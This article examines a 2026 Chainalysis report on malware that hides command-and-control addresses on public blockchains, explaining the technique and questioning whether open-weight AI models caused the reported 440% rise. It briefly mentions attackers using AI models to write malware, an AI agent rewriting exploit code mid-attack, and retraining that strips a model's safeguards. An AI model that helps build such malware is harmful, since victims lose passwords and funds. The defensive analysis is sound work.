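# Open-source AI and the 2026 surge in blockchain-assisted cyberattacks

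## How malware uses a public blockchain

On 17 September 2026, the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis reported in *EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops* that attackers' use of public blockchains to pass instructions to malware had risen 440% since powerful Chinese open-source AI models appeared in mid-2025. Groups working for governments, including those of North Korea and Iran, accounted for most of the activity.

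### How malware finds its operator

Malware is software planted on someone's device to steal from them, spy on them or control the device. Most of it is of little use without a command-and-control server, the computer that sends it orders and collects the data it steals. The machines in a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator), for example, sit idle until orders arrive. *The Challenges of Blockchain-Based Naming Systems for Malware Defenders*, by Randall, Hardaker and colleagues, describes this server as the obvious weak link. If defenders take it offline and the infected machines cannot find its replacement, the operator loses all of them at once, along with the effort that went into infecting them.

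For this reason malware authors seldom write one fixed address into the program. Most have relied on ordinary domain names, which the operator can point at a new server when the old one goes down. But the registrar, the company that sells the domain name, can delete it or "sinkhole" it, which means sending its traffic to a harmless machine and locking the record against changes. Some registrars do this voluntarily when they learn of abuse. Others act under a court order, such as a warrant obtained by US law enforcement or the orders Microsoft has obtained against botnets under trademark law. Operators responded with programs that generate a long list of domain names from the date. They register only a few at a time, so losing one does little harm. Defenders then have to register or block the entire list, which is expensive but has worked.

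Attackers can instead post the address on somebody else's website. Security researchers call this a dead drop resolver, after the way spies leave a package at an agreed spot to avoid meeting. Netskope's *Blockchain dead drop resolvers explained* gives Telegram channel descriptions and paste sites, where anyone can post text, as earlier examples. Traffic to a popular site attracts little attention, but the site's owner can delete the post.

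Randall and colleagues explain that malware operators want a system whose individual records nobody can remove and that is too widely used to block entirely. Social media meets only the second condition. The anonymity network Tor meets only the first, because so few people use it that some defenders block all of it. Cryptocurrency blockchains were, as far as Randall and colleagues knew, the first systems to both strongly resist censorship and attract many legitimate users.

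### From the lookup to the theft

A blockchain is a database with identical copies kept on many computers in many countries. Anyone can read a public blockchain, and anyone who pays the fee can add to it by sending a transaction. The entry stays for as long as the blockchain exists. Besides making a payment, a transaction can carry a short piece of data, much as a bank transfer carries a reference line. Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and similar blockchains also hold smart contracts, which are programs that any user can call. A contract can store data, and its author can keep the right to change that data later. Writing to a contract requires a fee, but reading from it is free and leaves no record on the chain.

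A "blockchain dead drop" is Chainalysis's term for malware instructions, or pointers to them, that an attacker leaves on a blockchain. An attack that uses one begins like any other. The victim opens a malicious download, runs a "coding test" from a fake recruiter, or installs a software package that someone has tampered with. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, says in *AI Fuels 440% Surge in Hackers Using Blockchains to Aid Attacks* (Claims Journal, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg) that blockchains typically play no part in this first stage.

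Once running, the malware requests a particular record from the blockchain. It normally sends the request through a company or volunteer that answers such queries for the public, because keeping its own copy of the blockchain would take far too much disk space and computing power. The reply is usually scrambled, and the malware decodes it with a method or key it already contains to get the address of an ordinary server. The infected device then contacts that server directly, downloads further malware or takes orders, and sends back passwords, files or the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. If defenders seize the server, the operator sets up another and writes its address to the blockchain, where every infected device finds it at the next lookup. Some operators also store the next piece of malicious code on the blockchain, so they need one fewer server, but they still need a machine to receive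 the stolen data.

How an operator changes the server address depends on whether the malware reads it from a transaction or a contract. Nobody, including the operator, can edit the data in a past transaction, so malware that reads only one particular transaction can't be given a new address when the server goes offline. Operators get around this by having the malware search an account's transaction history, so that a new transaction can supply a new address. A contract is simpler because the malware sends it the same request every time, and the operator overwrites the address it returns. The old addresses remain on the chain in the transactions that wrote them. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025), Google's account of a North Korean campaign, describes a single operation that used both methods, with an updatable contract pointing to data in transactions.

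This technique gives attackers durability. Chainalysis states that it adds no destructive power; password-stealing malware that finds its server through a blockchain steals the same passwords as malware that uses a domain name. Attackers use the blockchain's public, permanent storage as its designers intended, without breaking it. The Korean journalist 채 (2026) reports in *체이널리시스, 북한·이란 악성코드 블록체인에 숨긴 “데드드롭” 440% 급증 경고* that, according to Chainalysis, nobody has cracked the encryption of Bitcoin, Ethereum or any other network involved.

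The blockchain record is more durable than the route by which malware reaches it. Kojusner and colleagues stress that neither of the two groups they studied read the blockchain directly. Both used centralised services, which can monitor traffic and suspend users. When Google contacted such services, some acted quickly, but several others did not respond. Randall and colleagues had earlier found the same dependence on intermediaries, but warned that malware could avoid it by using "light clients", programs that fetch records without storing the whole chain and are small enough to fit inside malware. Defenders would then have to fall back on blocking the addresses through which new participants join the network.

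Permanence also has a disadvantage for attackers. Every update they post stays public, so investigators can connect campaigns that would otherwise look unrelated. Victims' lookups are free reads that leave no record on the chain, so it shows how often operators wrote to it but not how many infected devices read the updates.

### From Namecoin to EtherHiding

The technique is more than a decade old. 채 traces it through the Necurs botnet in 2013, the Glupteba botnet in 2019 and the ClearFake campaign in 2023. The original security research supports that sequence, though some details need correcting.

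The Necurs malware used Namecoin, a modified copy of Bitcoin for registering .bit domain names, which no registrar can revoke. MalwareTech's *Necurs.P2P* (2016) cites a September 2013 post by the security company Blue Coat about a Necurs variant that used .bit names for its servers. David Sancho and Robert McArdle of Trend Micro published a study the same month, which, according to CoinDesk's *Trend Micro Report Finds Criminals Unlikely to Abuse Namecoin*, examined Necurs-family malware that repeatedly contacted four .bit names. Sancho saw strong similarities to a botnet that Polish authorities had shut down by sinkholing its domains. If the same operators ran both, they had moved to domains that authorities could no longer sinkhole that way.

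This was cruder than a modern dead drop, since the malware was looking up a domain name in a register built for domain names. Bitsight's *Joint Effort with Microsoft to Disrupt Massive Criminal Botnet Necurs* describes malware that used .bit names only as a fallback if a built-in list of addresses failed.

Sancho and McArdle expected few other criminals to use .bit domains. As Trend Micro's *Bit Domain Used To Deliver Malware and other Threats* explains, a computer could not reach .bit names without a change to its network settings, which an alert administrator would notice. They underestimated uptake. *How the Rise of Cryptocurrencies Is Shaping the Cyber Crime Landscape* (Eitzman, Goody and Valdez, 2018) listed eleven malware families that used Namecoin domains. But access did turn out to be the weak spot, because several of those families depended on OpenNIC, a volunteer service that translated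 .bit names into addresses. Security companies began to block OpenNIC's servers, and in June 2019 its volunteers voted to drop .bit. Blocking Namecoin affected almost nobody else. Randall and colleagues cite a survey, conducted four years after Namecoin's launch, that found meaningful web content at only 28 of 120,000 Namecoin domains.

Blocking Bitcoin would disrupt far more legitimate users. *ZombieCoin 2.0* (Ali, McCorry and colleagues, 2017) described how a botnet could receive commands over the Bitcoin network, and in September 2019 researchers caught criminals doing something similar. Trend Micro's *Glupteba Hits Routers and Updates C&C Servers* describes malware that stole browser data and turned routers into relays for spam. If its operators lost a server, they could send a Bitcoin transaction with the new domain encrypted in the data field. Infected machines searched the relevant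 transactions, decrypted the field and reconnected.

Nozomi Networks' *A Deep Dive into Glupteba Internals* points out that only someone with the private keys to the operators' Bitcoin addresses could announce a new server this way. Defenders therefore could not post a false one. But the decryption key was in the malware, so Trend Micro's researchers could decode the field and identify the current server.

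The name EtherHiding comes from the title of an October 2023 investigation of ClearFake by the security company Guardio. ClearFake's operators broke into WordPress sites, more than 500 of them in one two-week period, and showed visitors a convincing demand to update their browser. The "update" was a program that steals passwords and other data. Guardio and Krebs on Security (2023) both report that the operators moved their files to BNB Smart Chain because the internet company Cloudflare, which had hosted them, blocked their accounts. One account places the move in mid-2023, but according to Guardio's reading of the blockchain's records, the contract dates from 9 September.

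The contract did little more than store a piece of text and return it on request. Creating or updating it cost between 2 and 60 US cents each time. The operators switched to a new domain almost daily as defenders blocked the old ones, using at least thirty in all. Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange behind BNB Smart Chain, could not shut the contract down and could only label it as malicious on a public website that visitors to a hacked WordPress page had no reason to check. ClearFake partly differs from Jardine's account of the first stage, because code on the chain helped produce the fake update notice, but the attackers still needed a hacked website and a visitor who clicked.

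All three cases predate the model releases that Chainalysis uses as its starting point, and ClearFake predates them by nearly two years. Chainalysis does not dispute this. According to Claims Journal, it argues that powerful new open-source models let hackers carry out an existing kind of attack on a larger scale.

### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model of this kind is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which its developer sets by training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it privately and train it further. Further training can weaken or remove its safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send their requests over the internet to the developer's service. The developer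 can monitor these requests and block people who abuse the service.

Claims Journal reports that hackers can modify a model they run themselves, whereas OpenAI and Google can block access to their services when they detect abuse. In the same article, Vitaly Kamluk, founder of the cybersecurity consultancy TitanHex, says that using a model independently gives malicious developers more privacy and control. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can also watch for abuse and close accounts, but an attacker can avoid that oversight by downloading the weights.

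Chainalysis and Bloomberg use the term "open-source", while *Blockchain-assisted cyberattacks surge fivefold, driven by Iranian and North Korean state actors* (Uko, 2026) uses the more exact "open-weight". Open-source software comes with source code that others can use to inspect, change and rebuild it. Many developers of models described as open-source release the weights but withhold the training data or some of the code that produced the model, so outsiders cannot rebuild it from scratch. This hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only the weights to run and alter the model. Developers also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and later changes to the official version do not affect those copies.

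## The count behind the 440% figure

Chainalysis counted malicious writes, each a single transaction or contract update that puts malware instructions, or a pointer to them, on a blockchain. The two averages behind the headline are 2.06 and 11.1 writes a day. According to Claims Journal, the lower average covers the period before the Chinese models appeared in mid-2025. The higher average is about 5.39 times the lower one, a rise of 439%, or roughly 440%.

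Those rates equal about 750 writes a year before the change and 4,050 after it. The nine extra writes a day could come from nine operators who each change a server address once a day, or from one operator whose script does so every two hours and forty minutes. Cost would hardly deter either, since at the 2 to 60 US cents per update that ClearFake's operators paid in 2023, all 11.1 daily writes would cost between 22 cents and $6.66.

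### How Chainalysis found the writes

Chainalysis identified more than 15 campaigns that use blockchain dead drops. The firm reportedly tracks this activity on five major blockchains and across more than ten named malware families. Its published chart covers only attributed writes, so it omits any that nobody has connected to a known operation.

Investigators often start from the malware. A captured copy must contain a way to find the right account or contract, and once investigators have that address, they can read everything the operator has written there. According to 채, Chainalysis advises defenders to track operators' wallets and contracts, the money moving between them, and the record of updates. Chainalysis found one wallet on the Polygon blockchain managing several contracts for a Russian-speaking criminal group that rents out malware, with separate contracts for separate customers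 or campaigns.

Identifying who is behind a campaign is harder than finding the data it writes to a blockchain, because a wallet doesn't identify its owner. Chainalysis's main North Korean example is a group called UNC5342. Google had also tracked that group's use of blockchains, starting in February 2025.

### Two growth rates and their dates

The title of Chainalysis's report gives a "5.2x Surge YoY", meaning that activity reached 5.2 times its level of a year earlier, a rise of 420%. The summary gives a 440% rise since the launch of the Chinese models. Both can be correct because they compare different periods. The first compares a recent period with the same period one year before, while the second compares the time after the model releases with the time before them. The periods overlap heavily, so similar results are unsurprising, and the 420% figure does not independently confirm the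 440%.

News outlets often merged the two figures. According to 채, the trade site BlockchainReporter reported them separately, as a 420% rise over the past year and a 440% rise since attackers began using Chinese open-source models to write malware. But the summary at the top of 채's article gives the 440% rise as "in one year", and Claims Journal gives it as "in less than a year". Uko writes of a fivefold surge in the headline, which is a fair rounding of either figure, and a 440% rise in the description below it.

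"Less than a year" also fits poorly with the dates, since July 2025 to the report's publication on 17 September 2026 is more than 14 months. The most likely explanation is that the data stop well before publication. 채 gives the state-linked groups' shares as of the second quarter of 2026, which ended on 30 June. A count that began some days into July 2025 and ended on that date would cover slightly less than twelve months. This is an inference from the dates of the shares, and the averages may have a different cut-off.

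The starting date of the earlier average matters more and is less certain. Chainalysis describes the state-linked share in early 2024 as negligible, so its tracking reaches back at least that far. If the earlier average also covers early 2024, a long quiet stretch could pull it down. For example, if writes had climbed steadily from zero to four a day by June 2025, the average for the whole period would be about two, close to the published 2.06. The later average of 11.1 would then be only 2.8 times the level attackers had already reached when the models came out.

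The year-on-year figure partly avoids this problem. If the data end in mid-2026, its base period can't begin before mid-2024, and activity is still 5.2 times the base. A quiet start to 2024 therefore can't explain most of the rise. Growth between mid-2024 and mid-2025 could explain part of it, but measuring how much requires a monthly or quarterly series.

### The share of state-linked groups

Chainalysis attributes the majority of dead drop activity to state-linked groups. Its more exact figures show that groups tied to North Korea and Iran made up about two-thirds of the activity it newly observed each quarter, while state-linked groups made up about half of all the activity it had tracked. "Majority" therefore describes new activity better than the whole record.

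The late arrival of these groups could explain the gap between two-thirds and a half. As a rough check, suppose that Chainalysis's record began in January 2024, that state-linked groups wrote nothing until mid-2025, and that they made two-thirds of all writes from then until June 2026. The published averages would give about 1,130 writes in the first eighteen months and 4,050 in the following twelve. State-linked groups would have made 2,700 of the 5,180 writes, or 52%. The mid-2025 start is a simplification, since UNC5342 was already active in February 2025, but the published numbers are at least consistent with one another.

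If "activity" here means writes, the shares also give a rough idea of who drove the increase. State-linked groups made two-thirds of the 11.1 daily writes, or 7.4, and everyone else made 3.7. Before mid-2025, the two together made only 2.06 a day. Writes by ordinary criminals and unidentified operators must have risen by at least 80%, since they made at most 2.06 a day before. By the same reasoning, state-linked groups must have added at least 5.3 of the nine extra daily writes. So most of the rise, but not all of it, came from state-linked groups. This matters for any explanation of the increase, including AI, because government hackers and people new to crime lack different skills.

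### Why a write is not an attack

Chainalysis uses the phrase "Blockchain-Assisted Cyberattacks" in its title, and many outlets took the 440% as a rise in attacks. In Uko's description, "attacks" rose by that amount. One version of the headline for Udinmwen's (2026) *AI is helping hackers hide malware instructions on blockchains* also attributes the rise to unrestricted AI models, which "have pushed these attacks up 440%". Claims Journal more carefully refers to "instances of malware instructions", but then shortens this to "cases", which readers could easily take to mean victims.

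A write is a step an operator takes to keep a campaign running, so the number of writes doesn't measure how many devices were infected. An operator can infect thousands of devices after a single write if the server stays online, or can post a new address every day and infect nobody. Chainalysis told Bloomberg that it had not tracked how many attacks succeeded or how much money victims lost.

Better defense can increase the number of writes. When security companies blocked a ClearFake domain, the operators had a reason to post another address. If defenders took down servers twice as fast in 2026 as in 2024, the same campaigns with the same number of victims could produce about twice as many writes.

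The design of a campaign also affects the number. UNC5342 keeps pointers on two blockchains, Tron and Aptos, so infected devices can try one if the other fails. Updating both may take two writes where a simpler campaign needs one. The Polygon group could instead cause attackers to be undercounted, because one infrastructure operator's writes may serve several criminal customers.

Counting victims directly would be better, but blockchains have made that harder. *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes how researchers sinkhole a domain that malware relies on, then use the traffic from infected machines to map the victims and notify the affected organisations. They cannot sinkhole a blockchain record, though the companies that relay the malware's lookups may have some of the same information in their traffic records.

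TRM Labs, another blockchain analytics firm, counts something closer to attacks. Claims Journal cites the firm's total of 207 crypto hacks in the first half of 2026, up roughly 150%, which implies about 83 in the comparison period. The 150% and 440% figures appear in the same article, but they count different things and may be largely unrelated. Thieves can rob a cryptocurrency exchange without using a dead drop, and malware that does use one may steal browser passwords from people who own no cryptocurrency.

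The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 reports Chainalysis's separate statistics on stolen funds in *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026). Suspected North Korean attacks accounted for nearly 89% of reported losses from crypto hacks in 2026 up to 29 October, compared with 15% in 2021. Over the same years, the average loss per attack rose from about $51 million to $186 million. With averages that large, a few thefts can determine the annual total. Attackers stole about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance on the last day of the period, and 品傳媒 notes that reports of the statistics did not make clear whether they included this theft. The 89% covers suspected North Korean hacks in general, so it does not measure how much money thieves took using dead drops.

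### What could distort the count

Chance is the easiest explanation to exclude, but the evidence against it is weaker than the number of writes implies, because writes come in series from the same operators. If they were independent events, a year at the old rate would bring about 750, give or take a few dozen, and chance would not produce 4,050. The number of campaigns is a better measure of the strength of the evidence, and Chainalysis has identified only somewhat more than 15.

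With so few campaigns, one very busy operator can change the average substantially. The increase amounts to about 3,300 extra writes over a year, which a single automated campaign posting 100 updates a day would produce in 33 days. The actor shares make a single source unlikely, because writes increased both among state-linked groups and outside them, again assuming that the shares refer to writes. But two or three operators could still account for most of the growth. Unlike the two averages, a breakdown by campaign, or simply the number of campaigns active in each quarter, would answer the question.

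The small base also makes the percentage sensitive to anything Chainalysis missed. The table adds to the count one hypothetical campaign that makes one write a day, about as often as ClearFake's operators changed domains in 2023.

| Hypothetical missed campaign | Writes a day before | Writes a day after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (published figures) | 2.06 | 11.1 | 439% |
| Active only before mid-2025 | 3.06 | 11.1 | 263% |
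| Active only after mid-2025 | 2.06 | 12.1 | 487% |
| Active throughout | 3.06 | 12.1 | 295% |

One overlooked campaign in the earlier period would cut the rise from 439% to 263%, while one in the later period would raise it only to 487%. Even 263% is a large increase, so an error of this size would not erase the growth. But it makes the difference between, say, 300% and 440% too uncertain to rely on.

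Chainalysis has revised other statistics upward after finding older activity. TodayOnChain's *Crypto crime topped $150 billion in 2025 as state-backed actors scaled onchain* summarises its estimate that illicit cryptocurrency addresses received $154 billion in 2025. Chainalysis calls this a lower bound because it keeps updating its historical data, and its estimate for 2024 had risen significantly after one year. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), which first published the 2024 estimate, said that 2024 looked like a drop "according to our metrics today". Those totals measure money, and revisions to a count of malware writes could be smaller or larger. Still, analysts have had less time to discover a campaign that began in spring 2026 than one that began in 2024, so later discoveries should add more to the recent average. If they do, the published rise is too low.

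Better detection could push the count the other way. Security companies paid more attention to the technique after Google published its findings on North Korea in 2025, and people who look harder find more. In PYMNTS's *Crypto Crime Hits Record Levels as Nation-States Dodge Sanctions*, Chainalysis's Jardine makes a related point about crypto crime in general, saying that its scale "might at first seem large" but can't be separated from the visibility that produced it.

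Blockchain records are permanent, which partly answers this objection. An analyst who learns in 2026 to recognise a certain kind of malicious contract can search for it in the records from 2024, which would be impossible with deleted web pages. This works well when the contract is recognisably malicious, but badly when only a copy of the malware would show what the record was for. A campaign that ended in 2024 may have left no copy, and its writes would then be permanently missing from the earlier average. The published averages cannot rule this out, and the table shows that this kind of omission would inflate the rise most.

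Some writes are very hard to recognise. Antipov (2026), in *Ethereum стал тайником для управляющих серверов хакеров КНДР*, reports that North Korean hackers have encoded a server's internet address and port number in the recipient address of an Ethereum transaction. An Ethereum address is 20 bytes long, and an ordinary internet address and port need only six. Nobody needs to own the recipient address. To an observer without the malware, the transaction looks like an ordinary payment with no message attached. Antipov's article appeared twelve days after Chainalysis's report, and it is unclear whether the count includes such transactions.

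The count also covers only the five blockchains that Chainalysis follows. Attackers who move to a different blockchain drop out of the count, while a campaign that moves onto one of the five looks like growth. Raghuprasad, who works for the security company Cisco Talos, lists Bitcoin transactions, smart contracts on Ethereum-compatible blockchains, Tron wallets and Solana's memo feature among the places where attackers now store server addresses. His list supports Chainalysis's broader account of a technique that has spread well beyond its origins, but it isn't evidence for the size of the increase.

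Chainalysis also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells blockchain monitoring to police forces, financial companies and cybersecurity teams. Its report says that traditional security products can miss activity on blockchains, leaving "a visibility gap that blockchain intelligence can help close". This interest is a good reason to be wary of the framing, particularly the title's use of "cyberattacks" when the report counted writes. It is a weaker reason to doubt the numbers, because the writes are public. A competitor with the same list of accounts and contracts could repeat the count and quickly find any writes that Chainalysis had invented. Checking the choice of campaigns would take more work, since the competitor would have to search for operations missing from the list, especially those that ended before July 2025.

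## What the reports say AI did, and what the timing shows

A transaction that holds a server address looks the same whether a person, a simple script or an AI model prepared it, so even a perfect count of malicious writes would not show which tools produced them. The link between the 440% rise and AI is therefore based on timing, and news outlets described that link in very different ways.

### From "since" to "pushed up"

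Chainalysis wrote in its summary that blockchain dead drops had surged 440% "since the launch of" high-capacity Chinese open-source models. Read literally, this gives only a starting date. But most readers will take the launch as an explanation for the surge, because the same sentence describes the models as placing "no restrictions on generating malicious code", a detail that would be irrelevant if the launch only marked a date.

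The Bloomberg article in Claims Journal presents AI as a cause of the surge. Its headline begins "AI Fuels 440% Surge", and its first sentence says open-source AI is making it easier for hackers to hide malicious code on blockchains. Udinmwen's article for TechRadar made the strongest claim, that AI models "have pushed these attacks up". The same article also appeared under a milder title, in which AI "is helping" hackers, and under a third that doesn't mention AI. Uko's headline for Tom's Hardware, about the same report, instead describes the surge as "driven by" Iranian and North Korean state actors and open-weight models as only "linked to" an increase in attacks.

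According to 채, the link exists because capable AI tools lowered the expertise needed to build command-and-control infrastructure. 채 also reports Chainalysis's caveats that its method does not single out any model and cannot establish that AI alone caused the surge.

Saying that AI may not be the only cause still implies that it is one of them. AI's role remains a hypothesis unless there is evidence that the attackers used these models.

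### Skill, volume and open models

The headlines combine three claims that need different evidence: that AI lowered the skill an attacker needs, that AI raised the volume of malicious writes, and that open-weight models in particular were responsible. Skilled hackers could use AI to work faster and raise the volume even if no beginners joined in. Beginners could also get all their help from closed models.

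The blockchain part of an attack never took very much skill. Kojusner and colleagues call using Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain this way "straightforward", because it only involves calling a custom smart contract. UNC5342, the North Korean group they studied, could make some of its lookups with a free access key that a blockchain data service offers to developers. AI could help more with the rest of the attack, such as the malware or the fake recruiter's messages.

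Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, an attack in which an AI agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told Axios that someone with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" might be able to run the same kind of operation. They might not run it well, though. Another analyst pointed out that AI may have invented the attackers' bitcoin address and that the attackers had failed to encrypt the victim's data in a recoverable way.

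Posting more writes doesn't require AI, since a few lines of ordinary code can update a contract every hour. But AI could raise the number indirectly by letting the same people run more campaigns, each with its own contract to maintain, or by helping them replace servers faster after a takedown. According to Claims Journal, Chainalysis attributes the larger scale of the attacks to open-source models and their greater sophistication to state involvement. Chainalysis's own figures don't fit this explanation well, because state-linked groups probably made most of the extra writes. The explanation works only if those groups were also using the models.

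Some of the best evidence that AI helps less skilled attackers comes from a closed model rather than an open one. BeInCrypto's *AI Is Handing Hackers Tools That Once Belonged to Elite Attackers* reports a year-long Anthropic study of 832 accounts the company had banned. The share of attackers Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. That supports the idea that AI lowers the skill needed for an attack, but these attackers were customers of a developer that could watch them and close their accounts.

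### The models that came out in mid-2025

Chainalysis's summary does not name a model, but developers' announcements point to several candidates. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025 and promoted it for coding and for "agentic" work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Alibaba followed on 22 July with Qwen3-Coder, a model built for programming, and Z.ai released GLM-4.5 on 28 July. All three companies published the weights. The launch dates do not show how readily such models produce malicious code, which has to be tested.

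These models were large. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, and running it privately takes a server with several expensive processors. At the end of July, Alibaba released a much smaller Qwen3-Coder that can run on a powerful desktop computer, but a beginner who wanted one of the biggest models would probably have rented access from a hosting company, which can watch for abuse. Attackers with money and technical staff therefore had the most to gain from running a model privately, so the strongest July releases fit state-linked groups better than newcomers.

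July was also a rather arbitrary starting point. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. Alibaba released its Qwen3 family in April, and DeepSeek updated R1 in May. An analyst who took R1 as the first powerful Chinese open model would divide the data almost six months earlier. Kojusner and colleagues first saw UNC5342 use a blockchain in February 2025, a few weeks after R1 came out. Someone could also use that timing to link open models to the attacks, with just as little evidence.

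### What a before-and-after comparison needs

Comparing averages before and after an event can show that the event caused a change only under demanding conditions. The earlier trend has to be stable, or known well enough to project forward. The analyst has to choose the dividing date before looking at the data. There should be a comparison group that the event did not affect, and nothing else that could affect the averages should have changed at about the same time.

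A stable trend is the hardest condition to check from two averages. Suppose the earlier average covers January 2024 to June 2025, and malicious writes doubled every six months, with no change of pace in July. If they averaged 2.06 a day over those eighteen months, they would average about 10.6 a day over the next twelve. That is close to the published 11.1, even though growth in this example does not speed up when the models come out.

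Doubling every six months fits the figures imperfectly, because it produces fourfold growth in a year and Chainalysis reports 5.2 times. Slower growth would leave more to explain. If writes had climbed in a straight line from zero in January 2024, the same earlier average would lead to only about 5.5 a day in the following year, half the published figure. Steady doubling would also need a cause, but one already at work before July 2025. The two published averages are not enough to tell these cases apart.

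Chainalysis's summary also does not explain why it chose mid-2025 as the dividing date. If its analysts had predicted in early July that the new models would raise the number of writes, and the number had then risen, the timing would be fairly strong evidence of a link. If they noticed the rise first and then looked for a cause near its start, the evidence would be very weak, because Chinese developers released notable open models in most months of 2025. Repeating the comparison with other dates, such as the release of R1, would be a simple check. If January or April gives a similar jump, the comparison gives no particular reason to credit the July models.

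Attackers would have needed weeks or months to try out a model, build something with it and deploy the result, so any effect of the July releases should appear gradually from late summer. A sharp rise in the first days of July would suggest another cause.

No outlet reports a comparison group, such as malware that finds its server through Telegram channels or paste sites. AI can write the code for that kind of lookup as easily as for a blockchain lookup, so if AI drove the growth, both kinds of malware should have become more common. If only the blockchain kind did, the cause is more likely to be specific to blockchains, such as lower fees or growing familiarity with the technique.

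Legitimate traffic offers a rough baseline. ForkLog reports that, according to BNB Smart Chain's developers, fee cuts in April 2024 and May 2025 raised daily transactions by 140%, to more than 12 million. If malicious writes had grown at the same rate, they would have reached 2.4 times their old level instead of 5.4 times. So general growth in blockchain use probably does not explain the whole rise. The comparison covers only one of the five blockchains that Chainalysis follows, over a somewhat different period, and it can't separate AI's effect from that of other factors specific to attackers.

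### What else changed

Of the many things that changed, the arrival of state-linked groups is the best documented. Google had not seen government hackers use the technique until UNC5342 adopted it in February 2025, five months before Kimi K2 was released. By early June the group had updated one contract more than 20 times, according to Kojusner and colleagues, or about once every six days. At that pace, state-linked groups would need around thirty such contracts to produce the minimum of 5.3 extra writes a day that Chainalysis's shares imply. UNC5342 also posted frequent transactions on Ethereum, so its real output was higher. Going from one experimental contract to steady use across several operations could produce a large rise without any new software tools.

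A second North Korean operation shows how the choice of date can mislead. Crystal Intelligence's *How we proved North Korea’s blockchain malware campaign* (2025) traced the money used to pay fees for a group of malicious transactions on four blockchains. The operators moved funds into place between October 2024 and April 2025, then ran the operation from early June through November. Chainalysis may not have counted this campaign. If it did, and its later period starts in July, about five of the operation's six months would count as coming after the Chinese models, although preparations began at least eight months before Kimi K2 existed.

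Crystal Intelligence also found chest X-rays, legal documents and audio files in blockchain transactions, and interpreted them as tests of what the networks would accept. A group still learning a technique tends to use it more as its skill improves.

Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen UNC5142, the criminal group behind ClearFake, since late July 2025. A month earlier, Google had identified about 14,000 web pages with code that fitted the group's method. One of the technique's most prominent users therefore apparently became inactive in the month that divides the two averages. This makes the later growth more striking, because other operators had to replace UNC5142's writes before the total could rise. It also means that the two averages cover different sets of attackers.

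Publicity may also have contributed, though it came too late to start a rise in July. Google published its findings on 16 October 2025, and journalists such as Antoniuk of Recorded Future News reported that a state-sponsored group had adopted the method for the first time. Any hacker who read the coverage learned how the technique worked and that a well-resourced government found it worthwhile. Kojusner and colleagues worried that the technique would spread, mainly because several services that relay malware's lookups had ignored Google's warnings. If publicity mattered, the number of active campaigns should have climbed most steeply in late 2025 and early 2026.

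Rented malware is the most direct alternative to AI as an explanation for less skilled attackers. 채 reports that small operators with little technical ability can now rent infrastructure nearly as good as that of state-linked groups. A customer of the Russian-speaking service on Polygon doesn't need to know how to program or use an AI model, and each new customer may bring a new contract with its own updates. The owners of such a service could use AI to build it, in which case the two explanations overlap, but customers would still need less skill because they had bought a finished product.

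Raghuprasad attributes the move to blockchains to the long contest over takedowns. One earlier trick, domain fronting, made a connection to a malicious server look like traffic to a reputable site on the same hosting network. Cloud providers largely ended it by refusing connections whose outer and inner addresses didn't match. Each time defenders close such a route, blockchains become more attractive. This pressure has built up over many years, so by itself it explains a gradual rise better than a sudden one. But one large takedown came at about the right time. In May 2025 Microsoft, acting under a US court order, moved against about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a password-stealing program that ClearFake had often delivered. That gave criminals who saw it a new reason to stop relying on domain names.

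Fees fell in the same month. Okoth (2025) reports in *BNB Chain Validators Drove 90% Gas Fee Cut, Core Developers Clarify* that BNB Smart Chain lowered its gas price, the charge for each unit of computing work, from 1 gwei (a billionth of the network's currency unit) to 0.1 gwei. According to ForkLog, this and the 2024 cut lowered the median fee from 4 cents to 1 cent. A later cut to 0.05 gwei lowered the average transaction fee to about half a cent, based on figures in The Defiant's *BNB Smart Chain Users Consume 5 Trillion Gas Units*.

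Lower fees fit the timing of the surge at least as well as the AI models do, but the sums are tiny. UNC5342 paid an average of $1.37 per update, and it paid that much because it stored long pieces of code. Crystal Intelligence traced about $81,500 through the wallets of the operation it studied. Given these amounts, a government's hackers would hardly notice the saving. Lower fees could matter more to someone who automates thousands of small updates, or to a beginner who wants to experiment for almost nothing.

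Closed models also improved over the same months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025 and made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available the same day. OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, on 5 August and GPT-5 on 7 August. An attacker who started writing code with AI in the summer of 2025 therefore had good American options, both closed and open, so proof that AI drove the rise would not show that Chinese open models did.

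Of these alternatives, only the adoption by state-linked groups, which Chainalysis's own figures show, has better direct evidence than AI does. Several probably acted together. But so much changed within a few months that a jump between two averages is about what one would expect with or without the new models.

### Who made the extra writes

If AI lowered the skill these attacks require and so let in new operators, writes by operators without government backing should have grown strongly. The published figures allow a partial test of this prediction.

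As an illustration, if state-linked groups' two-thirds share of new activity applied to the whole later average, everyone else would account for 3.7 writes a day. How fast everyone else's writes grew depends on how many of the earlier 2.06 a day were theirs, which Chainalysis's published averages do not show.

| State-linked share of earlier writes | Other operators, writes a day before | Other operators, writes a day after | Rise among other operators | Their part of the nine extra writes |
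|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.06 | 3.7 | 80% | 18% |
| A quarter | 1.55 | 3.7 | 140% | 24% |
| Half | 1.03 | 3.7 | 260% | 30% |

If the earlier average reaches back to early 2024, when the state-linked share was negligible, the first row is probably the most accurate, and growth outside the state-linked groups would be closer to 80% than to 440%. Even in the last row, operators outside those groups account for less than a third of the extra writes.

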